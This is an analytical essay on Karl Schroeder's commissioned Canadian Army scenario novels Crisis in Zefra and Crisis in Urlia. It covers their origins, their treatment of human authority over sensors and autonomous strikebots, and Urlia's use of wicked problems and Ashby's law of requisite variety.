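# Crisis in Zefra and Crisis in Urlia, Karl Schroeder's scenario fictions for the Canadian Army

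## What the two books are and why the army commissioned them

*Crisis in Zefra* and *Crisis in Urlia* are two short novels that Karl Schroeder wrote for the Canadian Army. Each follows Canadian soldiers through a crisis in an invented foreign city, and each grew out of the army's earlier work on what its future might look like. The army wanted soldiers to read the stories and argue about them, and did not present either one as a prediction.

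Schroeder is a Canadian science fiction novelist from a Mennonite family, which made him an unlikely choice. In *Karl Schroeder interviewed by John Scalzi* (Boing Boing, 2006), he said that working with the military had never occurred to him until its researchers called. He has written eleven novels and holds a master's degree in strategic foresight, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Karl Schroeder, M.A.* Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to test present plans, rather than predicting one.

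The Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts' *Crisis in Zefra* (2005) is set in 2025 in an African city-state, where Canadian peacekeepers fight an insurgency while trying to help the city hold its first democratic vote. Schroeder puts the story at 27,000 words in *Scenario Fictions*, his account of the two commissions. With annexes, glossary and index, the paperback is about 150 pages long. The Department of National Defence published it in Kingston, Ontario.

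*Crisis in Urlia* is set in 2040 in a coastal city in what Schroeder calls the "Pakistani-Indian plurinational zone". The city is less than ten years old and has more than a million people. It is already short of food and water when a new disease breaks out, with a Canadian response team on the ground. The Canadian Army Land Warfare Centre, also in Kingston, published the book in 2014, and the electronic edition has 141 pages, according to the government's catalogue. Schroeder writes in *Crisis in Urlia published* that the book is about command and control, whereas Zefra stays mostly at the level of the squad.

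### How the army made Zefra

In 1997 the army set up the Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts in Kingston, a small group of officers and civilian defence scientists who advised the head of the army on what future conflicts to expect and what capabilities to build. In 2003 the directorate published *Future Force*, a study of army capabilities out to 2025. The director wrote in the introduction to *Crisis in Zefra*, the follow-up, that its purpose was to put some "meat on the bones" of the earlier study.

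Work on *Crisis in Zefra* began in late 2003. The credits name a research team of eight officers and three civilians, with Major Andrew Godefroy as coordinator and Kalman Andrasofszky as illustrator. Schroeder joined late. He told io9 in *Karl Schroeder Talks About Futurism vs. Science Fiction* that the army had run a series of foresight workshops and needed someone to condense stacks of papers into something a four-star general could follow. He and the army settled on a story. The army had invented the city, and he could do what he liked with it. As a result, readers usually can't tell whether a striking device in the book came from a workshop or from Schroeder.

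Sources differ slightly on when the book was written. Schroeder says the directorate hired him in spring 2005, but Regan Reshke, its science and technology adviser, wrote in volume 8.1 of the Canadian Army Journal (2005) that his office had prepared the book "last year", which would mean 2004. Schroeder's date looks right for the writing, because one footnote in the first part leads to a news story of 13 April 2005 and the layout stamp on the cover reads 20 June 2005. Reshke probably meant the research. If so, Schroeder wrote the book in about three months at most.

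One reason for writing a story instead of a shorter report was the general's patience. Schroeder had a better one, which he says he learned while writing. Each new technology seemed to imply one outcome on its own, but when he put several into the same plot, they affected each other in ways he had not foreseen, and cheap phones in the hands of a crowd kept defeating the expensive equipment. The researchers had asked for something like this from the start, a fictional world that would show the results of their exercises "all meshing together".

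The army argued for the books by pointing to how badly earlier expectations had held up. In an annex to *Zefra*, Godefroy noted that nobody in the late 1980s had predicted that the army would spend the following years in the Balkans and Afghanistan. On this view, an army that cannot forecast where its government will send it should practise thinking about places it has not been. When news of the sequel came out, Schroeder said in a newspaper interview that planning only a few months ahead is "like painting your windshield black and driving out on the highway", a remark he quoted in *Cat out of bag*.

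This is a good argument for writing several stories but a weaker argument for writing just one, because foresight works by comparing futures, and one vivid future can crowd out the rest. The directorate seems to have recognized the problem, since it described Zefra as only one possible future and asked readers what others there might be, but it did not print an alternative.

### What surrounds the story

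The plot takes up most of the book, but the directorate built a good deal around it to turn reading into discussion.

The story's most unusual feature is its footnotes, which run from number 3 to number 201 and are almost all bare links to web pages of the time. The note for the driverless taxi in the opening scene links to *Time* magazine's inventions of 2001. The one for the scouting robots links to a product page of the company iRobot, and the one for "smart dust", a scattering of tiny wireless sensors, links to a research page at Berkeley. Schroeder claims that all the technologies in the book were in development in 2005, however fantastic they sounded, and he offers the notes as evidence.

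The links are decent evidence that somebody in 2005 was building, selling or at least writing about something similar. They do not establish whether it would work on a hot street twenty years later. Their quality also varies a great deal. The link for a grenade that burns out nearby phones goes to Above Top Secret, a forum for conspiracy theories.

A discussion section follows each of the four parts. It has no answer key, and its questions fall under five headings: future security environment, emerging technologies, future battlespace, allied and adversary developments, and the human dimension. The directorate meant these sections to accompany Part I of *Future Force*. Some questions are about equipment, such as whether a soldier would prefer a partly effective upgrade now or a fully effective one after a long wait. Others are about the army's overall structure, such as whether it should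 organise itself around tailored task forces for missions abroad. Readers are also asked how accurate the depiction seems and what would make it more realistic.

Peter Gizewski, one of the civilians on the research team, contributed an annex that explains how a place like Zefra comes to fail. Population growth strains a limited supply of land and water, and ethnic groups quarrel over their shares. Foreign aid shrinks as the world economy weakens, and famine comes close. The government loses legitimacy, a radical movement organises against it, and the government's heavy-handed response makes matters worse. Tax revenue falls, which reduces the government's capacity to keep order. Gizewski mainly argues that these pressures reinforce one another, so a state can decline much faster than it would under any one of them alone. He states explicitly that no such country exists. The annex gives the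 story a causal background that the characters have little time to explain.

The book ends by inviting readers to comment and debate the questions on a website. In volume 8.4 of the Canadian Army Journal (2005), Colonel James Simms also asked readers to "deconstruct, analyze, and debate" the ideas with their peers and in the online forum.

### What scenario fiction is

Schroeder calls this kind of writing scenario fiction, meaning a story written to convey the results of a foresight study. He later wrote much shorter examples for talks, including one about a strike by workers who turn rubbish into feedstock for 3D printers. In *Foresight, Scenario Fictions*, he wrote that such stories replace a "long, tedious analysis of demographics and drivers" with something people remember.

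Several other categories closely resemble this one, and Godefroy's annex, a short history of fiction about the Canadian Army and its wars, includes examples of most of them.

A forecast commits its author to an outcome that later readers can judge right or wrong. H.H. Bryan made one in "The Infantry of 1965", which the *Canadian Army Journal* printed in 1949. He expected future land forces to consist mostly of infantry, all of it airborne, and he expected the overburdened private with clumsy boots to vanish within two decades. Godefroy noted drily that the army was still working on the boots. Officially, Zefra makes no such commitment, but the army's wording gave readers some reason to take it for a prediction. The preface describes the book as a "highly possible" vision of tomorrow, and Simms wrote of military fiction describing what might soon "become military fact".

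The directorate was careful not to present the book as doctrine, the army's approved way of operating. The cover carries a warning that nobody should quote it as an authority on any detail of "policy, doctrine, technique or procedure". The warning was useful because Zefra has a departmental publication number, B-GL-007-000/AF-001, much like those on the army's other official publications. (Urlia is AF-003 in the same series.) A scene in which a sergeant lets a robot do something is not evidence that the Canadian Army permits it.

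Training stories are harder to separate from scenario fiction, because Zefra borrows from them. The classic is *The Defence of Duffer's Drift* by Ernest Swinton, a British officer, which Godefroy dates to 1905. A young lieutenant in the South African War must hold a river crossing. He dreams the battle repeatedly, drawing lessons from each defeat and applying them in the next dream, until he wins. Zefra's discussion sections plainly descend from these pauses for lessons. But Swinton already knew the lessons, and he wrote in the foreword that the dreams were "not anticipations" but a record of experience. Zefra gives its readers questions instead, because the directorate did not have the answers in 2005.

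*First Clash* (1984), by the retired British major Kenneth Macksey, was a training aid. The Canadian Army commissioned it to help commanders in West Germany picture a battle group meeting a Soviet tank division, and Macksey used the army's organisation and equipment as they stood in 1984. His second book for the army, *Counterstroke* (1989/90), is closer to *Zefra*. It features a corps that existed only on paper, and according to its introduction, many of the units and machines in it might never exist.

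General Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War: August 1985* (1978) is hard to distinguish from scenario fiction. Hackett and a group of NATO analysts wrote it as a history of a war that had not happened. It looks forward and rests on expert judgement, and they said the only safe forecast was that nothing would happen exactly as they had shown it. Going by Godefroy's description, it differs from scenario fiction in that it was not written to report a separate foresight study and had no client who wanted the readers' comments back. These are differences of origin and use more than of content, and a reader might well miss them from the text alone.

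Writing for the army differed from writing ordinary science fiction mainly in the constraints other people placed on Schroeder. "As an SF writer I'm never required to be right", he told io9. For the army, he had to stay within a study he had not written and point to a real precursor for nearly every device. He also told io9 that he hoped to become a professional forecaster able to make rigorous predictions, a different job from the one he did on Zefra.

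The army liked to say that Zefra continued a tradition more than a century old. Schroeder went further, saying that the Canadian military had first hired a writer for such work over a hundred years earlier. Godefroy's annex does not support that stronger claim. The oldest Canadian war story he discusses at length, W.H.C. Lawrence's *The Storm of '92* (1889), had no backing from the militia department, and Swinton was British. Godefroy does mention fictional scenarios in the army's journals during the Cold War, but the book-length works he shows the army commissioning are Macksey's two, from the last years of that period.

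### JIMP and the three-block war

Two pieces of army vocabulary recur in both the books and the commentary on them.

The phrase "three-block war" comes from General Charles Krulak, a commandant of the US Marine Corps. It describes soldiers in a city handing out humanitarian aid on one block, keeping the peace on the next and fighting a high-intensity battle on a third, all at the same time. According to the cover, a routine patrol in Zefra turns into a three-block war. Lieutenant-Colonel Dave Banks, writing on Afghanistan in the same issue of the Canadian Army Journal as Reshke, remarked that the army's commander had just switched the army from preparing for the Cold War to preparing for the three-block war. To that extent, the story was set in 2025 but illustrated the army's priorities when it came out in 2005.

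JIMP, short for joint, interagency, multinational and public, is the army's label for working with the other services, other government bodies, allies and civilians. It is the proposed way of coping with the three-block war, since no infantry section can feed a city, police it and run its water supply. The idea is central to Urlia, while in Zefra it appears mostly as remote help, such as from a civilian interpreter in Ottawa who works live with a patrol in Africa.

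### The dates

Published accounts disagree about when Zefra takes place, but the best answer is 2025. Both the cover and Reshke give that date, it agrees with Schroeder's "about 20 years in the future", and it is the horizon of the study that the book illustrates. The preface gives "ten to fifteen years from now", which would be 2015 to 2020. *Planning For the Battlegrounds of the Future* (2009), on the personal blog Nexus of Assholery, put the story in 2030, and the introduction to David Perlmutter's interview with Schroeder in the *Journal of Mennonite Studies* refers to military operations "in thirty years". At one point in the story, the narrator places the ethnic cleansing of western Sudan thirty years in the past. If that means Darfur, where the killing began in 2003, the year is about 2033.

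Crisis in Urlia was published in 2014. The Lifeboat Foundation dates it to 2011, presumably because Vanguard, a Canadian defence magazine, printed an excerpt and promised the book for late summer or early fall of that year. The catalogue number, D2-324/2013E, contains the year 2013, but the copyright date is 2014, and Schroeder announced the book on his website on 9 May 2014. The ideas are older. Schroeder says the army hired him for the book in 2010, although the blog post shows that the plan for a sequel was public by February 2009. A note in the excerpt describes an example of augmented reality as "current in 2010", so anyone checking Urlia's picture of 2040 against events should count from 2010.

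## Human authority over machines in Crisis in Zefra

Apart from a short epilogue, *Crisis in Zefra* covers one day in April 2025, the eve of the city's first election in years. Sergeant Leslie Campbell takes three corporals into the old town to scan buildings missing from the army's computer model of Zefra, and a man on a rooftop hits their vehicle with a rocket-propelled grenade. He belongs to the Fanonist Irredentist Fellaheen, an anti-Western movement whose local leader, Mastan Nouria, wants foreigners and their media out of the city. The ambush is a distraction. A bomb at an aid station causes about twenty casualties, false text messages draw crowds that cut the city in two, and Nouria's men seize the only water treatment plant. Missiles fired from the plant blind the aerostat, a surveillance balloon over the city, and wreck the Canadian headquarters, while small drones bring in a nanotechnology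 weapon meant to kill recent arrivals. The plan fails. Campbell's patrol retakes most of the plant with the help of robots, Nouria's deputy Idris Kabadi turns on Nouria because the weapon threatens his family, and the vote is still set for the next day. Schroeder calls it a win for the good guys, "but not without consequences". At least four people die at headquarters, and the weapon leaves Corporal Arnold "Daz" Blackmore with a limp and a trembling hand.

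Machines take part in nearly all of this, but their authority varies widely from scene to scene. The scenes differ in what the machines can perceive, who has permission to use force, and how much of the fighting a person has handed over to them.

### What the machines perceive

Perception here means turning sensor readings into a claim about the world, such as "three armed men are standing in a stairwell." Corporal Michel Marchand accepts such claims without question. Early in the book, he changes a tyre that looks sound because the vehicle's diagnostics flagged it as worn, and his squad teases him for it.

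The aerostat gives some grounds for his faith. Its radar has recorded the city's traffic from fifteen kilometres up for weeks, so the software at headquarters has a good baseline for a normal morning. Warrant Officer Vandna Desai, who monitors the patrols, notices that children are streaming home from a school they have only just reached. Six pickup trucks have also left a compound that no truck had left in two weeks. Desai wonders about a holiday, but Major Monet, the operations officer, points out that the children wouldn't have gone to school on a holiday. Readers already know part of the reason, since Kabadi has just phoned his wife and told her to fetch their children. The software has detected the effect of that call but cannot explain it, and a warning reaches Campbell only moments before the grenade.

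The aerostat's recordings are more useful afterwards. Headquarters keeps forty-eight hours of video, so Desai can rewind to dawn, tag each truck and let the software follow it. She also tags the men who climbed out. She loses half of them in crowds, buildings or heat haze, but learns that many of the men went to the industrial area, across town from the trouble. Later a robot detects the smell of explosives on a car outside the Red Crescent compound, and Desai rewinds again, but the car has been there for the full two days and the recording goes back no further.

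The insurgents also fool the sensors. Campbell's patrol throws swarmbots, scouting robots slightly bigger than golf balls, into the building where the sniper is hiding. Their radar detects people by heartbeat and breathing, and it shows three in a stairwell. Desai says she has visuals and confirms three enemies. When a robot with a camera climbs the stairs, it finds three canisters the size of coffee cans, each topped with a pulsing rubber balloon that looks like muscle to the radar. Campbell concludes that three men have slipped away. Schroeder never makes clear what Desai saw, but if her picture came from the same robots, her confirmation added very little.

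At the water plant, insurgents have planted a worm, a program that copies itself through a network, in the smart dust sensors. It spreads through the channel the sensors use to pass software upgrades to one another. The sensors keep reporting all clear while armed men run over them. The aerostat's cameras show the attack plainly, but several minutes pass before anyone looks. Desai blames herself, while Monet blames himself for having too few analysts and decides to put more people on the cameras.

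The false video is meant to fool people instead of sensors. Nouria uses the engine of the popular computer game *Fire in the Gulf* to fake a scene of Canadian soldiers firing into a crowd, and news services pick it up. Ebun Ishangi, an interpreter in Ottawa who grew up in Zefra, spots the fake at once. Her colleague Raymond Torretti, a foreign affairs analyst, doubts that this helps, because viewers care more about how a picture makes them feel than whether it is real. He adds that the department cut its budget for countering propaganda to pay for new equipment. Analysts eventually point out on air that one face appears sixteen times in the crowd and that a cracked wall matches a stock pattern from the game. By then, foreign leaders have protested and a demonstration is forming outside Parliament.

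The Canadians may be preparing a fake broadcast of their own. In a conference call, Monet proposes to hijack Nouria's message and substitute another. Afterward, Torretti discusses game engines and asks for better photographs of Nouria. Schroeder doesn't return to the matter. The army's questions cover how soldiers might counter an enemy's information operations, but not whether Canada should forge a broadcast.

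After the first part, the Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts asks whether, and how far, soldiers should trust autonomous systems to tell them what is happening around them. The scenes suggest that soldiers should trust a system more when they can check it against a different kind of source. A camera exposes the false heartbeats, and the aerostat exposes the worm. After a missile blinds the aerostat, trusting the systems to the same degree becomes much more dangerous.

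### Who may fire

The patrol's permission to use force at a given moment depends partly on software. The soldiers' displays mark people with coloured icons, using blue for those who appear harmless, and a weapons lock comes on when too many people nearby are marked blue. The rifles still fire ordinary rounds, but grenades and the more powerful explosive rounds are unavailable, and the heavy weapons on the driverless vehicle behind the patrol will not work. Only Campbell, as patrol leader, can override the lock.

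Before releasing the weapons, Campbell gets his squad behind better cover and sends in the swarmbots. He remembers a tour in Pakistan, where close fighting among civilians drew so much criticism that it crippled the mission. The army changed its policy on locks afterwards, and Campbell suspects he will be the scapegoat if bystanders die. When he does release the weapons, he knows that an indicator will flash at headquarters and that somebody in Ottawa will probably see it. The lock leaves the decision to him but makes him take it openly, under his own name.

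Schroeder is a little careless with the lock. It is supposed to block grenades, but a page before the override, Campbell fires one that burns out the phones of two people filming the patrol. The lock may distinguish between types of grenade, though nobody in the story says so.

The directorate asks whether such locks are helpful or harmful in a city, and who should have the authority to release them. The ambush provides a good argument for giving that authority to the patrol leader. The explosion has cut the direct connection to headquarters, so if the decision had been up to Desai or Monet, nobody could have released the locks in those first minutes. The argument against is that Campbell is under fire and working from icons that depend on radar the insurgents have learned to fool.

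His decision also does harm. Blackmore fires rounds that suck the oxygen out of the sniper's room, and the only person the squad finds alive there is a boy called Suah. Campbell regards him as an enemy combatant. Ishangi questions him through a speaker in Campbell's suit and learns that the insurgents hired him as a courier and promised him a school place in the east. To her he is "a starving kid". She persuades him to say where the attackers have gone, and his tip about the water plant proves correct. Suah is later shot while riding with the patrol. The soldiers leave him at a medical centre, and Schroeder does not mention him again.

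People like Suah don't fit neatly into red and blue. Campbell has a status for uncertain cases, but a person has to apply it. Some young militiamen join the convoy on the way to the plant. When Ishangi hears three of them blaming the Canadians for a massacre at a checkpoint, Campbell marks them as indeterminate, with orange icons. Two of them later open fire on his squad. The icons give him just enough warning, and the squad shoots both men.

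The coalition's drones are on their way to intercept the aircraft carrying Nouria's weapon when the missile hits headquarters and cuts the link to command. Nobody has ordered them to engage yet, so they can only chase their targets around trees and power lines. By the time they start shooting, the enemy aircraft have reached the plant, and one comes straight at Campbell's patrol. Blackmore and Corporal Marcie Tam shoot it down while Campbell yells at them to cease fire, and the dust it releases injures Blackmore.

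Giving the drones permission to fire in advance would have put the city's residents at risk, because there were civilians in the line of fire. The human decision was already late before the communications link failed, and the failure then made the delay much longer.

One machine at headquarters, a laser in the courtyard, has standing permission to fire. It detects and destroys incoming weapons before any human is aware of them, and it works the first time insurgents attack. The second time, somebody, probably using a large slingshot, lobs tennis balls over the wall just ahead of the missile, which gets through while the laser is burning them. A system that fires only at objects raises fewer moral worries than one that fires at people, but this system's mistake leads to the deaths at headquarters.

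The swarmbots at the plant keep working through all this because Marchand is running them from the patrol's vehicle. Shortly before the missile strike, Desai had borrowed some of them to explore an air vent. The directorate asks readers whether such robots should be commanded by headquarters, which has a wider picture, or by the patrol on the spot. The Director General Land Capability Development's *Proceedings of the Army of Tomorrow Seminar Wargame* (2006) describes a related argument among soldiers at a 2006 exercise, set in a different invented country that is also called Zefra and shares an island with a neighbour. Some participants thought that a network made ownership of artillery irrelevant, while others insisted that somebody still had to decide where it went and what it supported. In the novel, sharing works as long as headquarters survives, and after that the patrol needs to be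 able to carry on alone.

### Handing over the fight

Delegation goes further than permission, because the machine also chooses how to attack, and sometimes whom to shoot and when. Mild forms of delegation appear from the beginning. Headquarters loads the route directly into the patrol's vehicle, so the soldiers are "just along for the ride", and the directorate asks readers how comfortable they would be taking mission orders entirely from a computer.

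The strikebots are a much stronger case. These armed robots look like black canisters with long dangling legs, and fans barely hold them up. Five arrive to storm the sniper's building. Campbell gives them his map and his list of enemies and civilians, and they run twenty-five simulations of the assault in the time it takes him to speak the order. When Blackmore finds them creepy, Campbell asks him whether he would rather go through the door himself. Something inside, perhaps a booby trap, promptly destroys one of the robots.

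In a later ambush, the strikebots, in autonomous mode, kill two men behind an overturned car and badly wound a third with a single grenade before Blackmore or Tam fires a shot. They then will not drive past the burning car, although there is plenty of room, so Campbell has Blackmore call headquarters for an override. Schroeder treats this as a joke about fussy robots, but it also illustrates badly placed limits, because the robots needed no one's approval to use the grenade.

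Driverless machines have a political advantage as well. Crowds stop the relief force on its way to Campbell but let its robots and automated vehicles through. Desai explains that people will stand in front of a tank if they know a human is driving it, but not if it has no driver. The protesters rely on a driver's reluctance to kill them and don't expect it from a machine, so they get out of the way.

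Blackmore's argument about the hostage rescue rests on the same idea. Campbell plans to send the robots to capture the plant's backup generator while his squad frees the workers, following the army's standard tactic of using humans wherever non-combatants are involved. Blackmore wants to swap the jobs. He hates robots "because you can't play 'em", and he thinks the captors will have the same difficulty. A captor can expect human soldiers to hesitate if he threatens a hostage, but he gains nothing by threatening one in front of a robot. In Campbell's terms, the hostages are an asset against soldiers but a liability against robots, because the captors still have to guard them.

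Campbell agrees, partly because the enemy seems to know the coalition's standard tactics. He also catches himself worrying about his career when he should be thinking about the people in the plant. The directorate later asks a related question about the liabilities of standard tactics against an unconventional enemy.

The rescue doesn't really prove Blackmore's claim that threatening hostages is pointless against robots. The two guards still threaten to kill the hostages if anyone comes closer. Campbell quickly sends in the strikebots, which spend less than a minute working through possible moves, then shoot the guard at the inner door and report a "low probability of hits on non-combatants". They kill the other guard when he stands up firing. The workers get out safely, but this seems to be mostly because of speed and good information.

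A deeper problem with the argument is that captors will give up on threats only if they believe the robots will attack regardless of what happens to the hostages, and an army might not want that reputation. Captors may also realise that a human can call the robots off, as Campbell did in the sniper's building. Sensible captors would then address their threats to him.

The most troubling use of the strikebots comes just before the rescue. Twelve insurgents with rifles stand behind the plant's steel walls, and the swarmbots work out their positions, locating one man's head to within half a centimetre. When the strikebots have enough information, they all fire through the walls at once. Campbell has already said that his side will have to take these men out, so in a loose sense he has made the decision, but Schroeder shows nobody giving the order to fire. By contrast, ten more swarmbots need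 Marchand's go-ahead to climb an air duct.

Nobody yet knows where the workers are. Campbell had guessed that the insurgents would keep a few of them at their posts to run the machinery. The radar that helped locate the twelve men works on the same principle as the radar that misidentified balloons as people that morning. If one of the twelve had been a worker, it's unclear who would have been responsible. Headquarters can see that Campbell activated the strikebots, as it could see him release the weapons lock, but that single act covers everything the strikebots do afterwards, including choices made too quickly for him to follow. Someone who never appears in the story must also have decided what probability of hitting a hostage counts as low.

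Schroeder avoids the issue by never showing a strikebot kill the wrong person. In the epilogue, Campbell has been promoted, and has not become the scapegoat he feared he would be. The directorate does ask about the legal, ethical and moral implications of robots attacking humans, after both the second and third parts, but readers would have a harder discussion if a strikebot had killed a hostage. Canada still faces the question. Reevely (2026) reported in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* that the country's stand against lethal autonomous weapons is under pressure.

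In another scene, several insurgents are still trapped in the plant's power station when the nanotechnology weapon arrives. Campbell wants time to negotiate their surrender, but Monet tells him to "leave it to the bots" and get out. Schroeder never says what happens to the trapped men, or whether a strikebot could accept a surrender.

The other scene is Nouria's death. The insurgents' pistols have a lock of their own and will not fire at a member carrying the right radio tag, so Kabadi shoots at a passing coalition drone instead. The drone turns towards the convoy, and coalition aircraft destroy the vehicles with both men inside. DNA tests later identify Nouria. Monet takes the gunfire for a pointless suicide. Crisis in Zefra leaves open whether any person approved the strike or knew who was in the vehicles.

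### Leaving the compound

With his headquarters in ruins, Monet orders everyone to disperse. His officers think he means spreading out under fire, but he wants them to go into "every neighbourhood" and talk to residents face to face. He has realised that the missile was another distraction and that Nouria's target is the city, not the base. Troops who stay behind walls and send out patrols are easy to lie about. That night his soldiers give residents satellite phones to replace the ones Nouria's electromagnetic weapons have knocked out, and Monet decides that the coalition won't return to its compounds for a while.

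He still relies on machines. Sitting on an armoured vehicle in the street, he reflects that he is surrounded by gunshot detectors, explosives sniffers, face-recognition cameras and lasers, most of which had sat idle inside the compound until then. The directorate describes this final part as a new way of operating that uses technology "to provide safety". The soldiers can live more openly among residents because machines are checking the residents.

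An old man then walks through the cordon with a bag of curry. He had offered some to Campbell's patrol that morning, but they declined because they were on duty. The sensors find no explosives on him, and Monet thinks the machines probably recognise him. The man asks for twenty dollars, double his internet price, to help pay for his son's university in Casablanca. Monet thinks this is outrageous but pays because he is hungry.

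## Command without an agreed problem in Crisis in Urlia

At the end of *Crisis in Zefra*, Major Monet sends his soldiers out to work among the residents because staying behind walls has failed. In *Crisis in Urlia*, set fifteen years later, working with residents is official policy, but the people working together don't agree on what is wrong with the city.

Urlia was built quickly, with what Schroeder calls "new money and Chinese kit-city technologies". It is already suffering from corruption, unstable politics, drought and famine when a new disease, the sweating sickness, breaks out. The Canadians on the ground belong to the Comprehensive Humanitarian/Environmental Response Team (CHERT), Schroeder's fictional successor to DART, Canada's real disaster response team. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Vandna Desai, has the same name as the warrant officer who tracked the trucks in Zefra, and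 is presumably the same woman after several promotions.

In the scene that Vanguard printed in 2011, Desai visits Hazir Rumay, a local gene splicer. His warehouse holds the eggs of 344 species, mostly birds, which he releases to fill gaps in the region's ecosystem. His own designers created more than a hundred of them. A rumour has spread that somebody engineered the sickness, and someone has thrown a Molotov cocktail at Rumay's door. Desai wants to know whether Rumay has undeclared customers, while Carter Arkin, a tropical disease specialist from Health Canada, goes to examine his worms. Rumay wants photographs of the visit. He plans to attach them to the whole block in augmented reality, the digital labels that people see through their glasses, so his neighbours will think the Canadians have cleared him. Then somebody fires a rocket from a window across the street.

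### Four futures for 2040

According to the government's catalogue entry for Schroeder's book, the scenario came from army work on several futures that Canada might face by 2040. The army looked that far ahead because, as Vanguard reported, it expects the equipment it buys to last at least thirty years.

Rostek, Gizewski and Reshke (2010) explained the method in *Conceiving an Army for the 21st Century*. Their small team at the Directorate of Land Concepts and Designs asked how the army should change to remain a key instrument of national power in 2040. They studied seven areas, including technology, economics and international law, and then drew "futures wheels", which have a trend at the centre, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in further rings. For example, growing global connection might weaken the state, which might produce regional superstates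 and new kinds of law. The team stopped at the third ring because the connections multiply into what futurists call "intellectual spaghetti".

From the wheels the team chose twelve drivers of change and ranked them by impact and uncertainty, relying on its own judgement. Energy and the environment scored high on both. Crossing the two gave four futures:

| | The world acts early on the environment | The world reacts to environmental crises |
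|---|---|---|
| **Energy is plentiful** | High-Octane "Green" World | Materialism Gone Mad |
| **Energy is scarce** | Recyclable Society | Global Quagmire |

The team required only that each future be "not implausible" and did not estimate how likely it was. None is peaceful. Even in the High-Octane "Green" World, natural disasters and climate change keep armies busy with relief work. In the Global Quagmire, states fight over fuel and water, cities cannot absorb the people arriving, and foreign aid dries up just as more people need it. The Recyclable Society is poor but careful, and its people barter and work from home much of the time. Materialism Gone Mad is rich and polluted, and refugees leave the places it has ruined.

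For Rostek and colleagues, a scenario is a story with a plot and a hero, set in one of these worlds. Urlia doesn't fit fully into any of the four. Its driverless taxis and constant computing suggest plentiful energy, and a crowded, hungry city with a new disease would suit Materialism Gone Mad. But Urlia also pays a wetland to clean its water, which belongs in one of the greener worlds. A city can differ from the world around it, but the mixture makes the story less useful as a test, because methods that work in Urlia might fail in the Global Quagmire, where there would be far less money for a Canadian team. The army kept working on the alternative worlds after the novel appeared, including in the Canadian Army Land Warfare Centre's 119-page *Canada’s future Army. Volume 3, Alternate worlds and implications* (2017).

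### What makes the problem wicked

Schroeder describes Urlia's crisis as a "wicked problem", a term that Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, set out in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973). They contrasted wicked problems with tame ones, such as forcing checkmate in five moves, where the chess player knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. Reducing street crime is a wicked problem because people who disagree about the causes of crime will also disagree about what would count as a cure. Of the ten features of wicked problems that Rittel and Webber listed, the most important are that nobody can state the problem definitively, that nothing marks when it has been solved, and that each attempted solution has consequences that planners cannot undo.

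The visit to Rumay shows the first feature. Arkin treats the sickness as a medical puzzle that may involve worms, the crowd outside treats it as a crime by gene splicers, and Desai wonders whether organised crime is involved. The first explanation would call for treating patients, the second for closing laboratories and the third for arresting gangsters. Rumay thinks the crowd is the urgent problem.

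Desai gives an example of a solution with lasting consequences when she tells Rumay that CHERT cannot just drop off water and leave, because a new desalination plant would affect local businesses. The city would have more water, but some of the people who now earn a living from its scarcity might be ruined, so people would disagree about whether the plant was a success.

Schroeder overstates, though, when he says the situation has no measure of success at all. Doctors can identify a pathogen and count new cases, and aid workers can count people who have gone without food, so these parts of the crisis are fairly tame. The wicked part is deciding which to address first when there isn't enough water, money or trust for all of them.

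### Ashby's law

The book's other borrowed idea is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby imagined a table with a row for every disturbance that might affect a system and a column for every response available to the regulator, the person or thing trying to keep the system steady. Each cell shows the outcome of one response to one disturbance.

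The law requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, meaning that a given response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. If that holds, the number of different outcomes cannot be less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

Suppose a commander faces 12 possible disturbances and has three responses: send water, send doctors or send soldiers. Whatever plan he follows, he must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, because using each three times would cover only nine. Under Ashby's condition, those four disturbances lead to four different outcomes. The commander therefore cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12 ÷ 3 = 4. With six responses the minimum falls to two, and he needs 12 responses to have any chance of producing the same outcome every time.

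The condition matters in a place like Urlia because some responses address more than one problem. Clean water helps in a drought and also prevents some diseases. If each response could bring two disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum in the example would fall from four to two with the same number of responses.

Schroeder states the law more loosely, writing that a control system needs "at least as many internal degrees of freedom as the system it models". This greatly overstates the requirement. Ashby's regulator has to match only the disturbances that affect what it holds steady, and it can tolerate some variety if several outcomes are acceptable. A thermostat, for example, can regulate a house's temperature while being far simpler than the house. Ashby's law also sets only a minimum, so a commander with twelve responses can still fail by choosing the wrong one or learning about the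 disturbance too late.

The two ideas also fit together less easily than Schroeder's summary suggests. Regulating a city, unlike counting outcomes, requires agreement about which outcomes are good, and in a wicked problem people disagree about that. More responses will help Urlia reach a goal, but its people will still have to choose the goal.

### The argument for a network

Crisis in Urlia mainly asks whether a traditional military and political machine can cope with such chaos without the "radical simplification" of martial law. Schroeder suggests that JIMP, the army's policy of working with other agencies, allies and civilians, might manage it with the help of new technology. He argues that a single chain of command has too few responses for a crisis like Urlia's, that martial law compensates by simplifying the city by force, and that a network of agencies, firms and residents can supply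 the missing responses.

The premise about the chain of command is partly right. Soldiers can carry water and guard a clinic, but they don't know which local laboratories belong to gangs, and they can't breed a bird to eat ticks. Rumay knows which laboratories the gangs own, and he sells such birds. However, a hierarchy doesn't have to be short of responses. An army contains thousands of people with different skills, and a commander who delegates can use many of them at once, as Monet did when he sent his troops into every neighbourhood. The shortage is worst when every action needs approval from the top, and an army could fix that without bringing in outsiders.

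Martial law simplifies the situation, which can be a sensible strategy in Ashby's terms. If a curfew prevents six of the twelve disturbances, three responses can in principle reduce the outcomes to two. A government fighting an infectious disease might also want one authority that can close roads quickly. But a curfew only controls what people do. It doesn't bring rain, and it creates new disturbances if families can't go out to find food or a doctor.

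A curfew also makes it harder to judge conditions in the city. Rumay's augmented reality glasses show him a "loitering index", a count of people hanging around in the street, which rose sharply before the last attack on his building. When the rocket hits, the index drops from about two dozen to zero because everyone has run away. A curfew would produce the same reassuring number, so an officer watching only the index could not tell whether people were calm or terrified.

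The most serious objection to the premise about the network is that more participants bring more disagreement and slower decisions. Suppose the army, a health agency and a water company each have three possible actions. Together they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, more than enough to match twelve disturbances. But if each will agree to only one action without weeks of talks, the network has only one combination available in an emergency, and twelve disturbances can produce twelve different outcomes. Three independent partners may therefore have less control than one commander with three responses.

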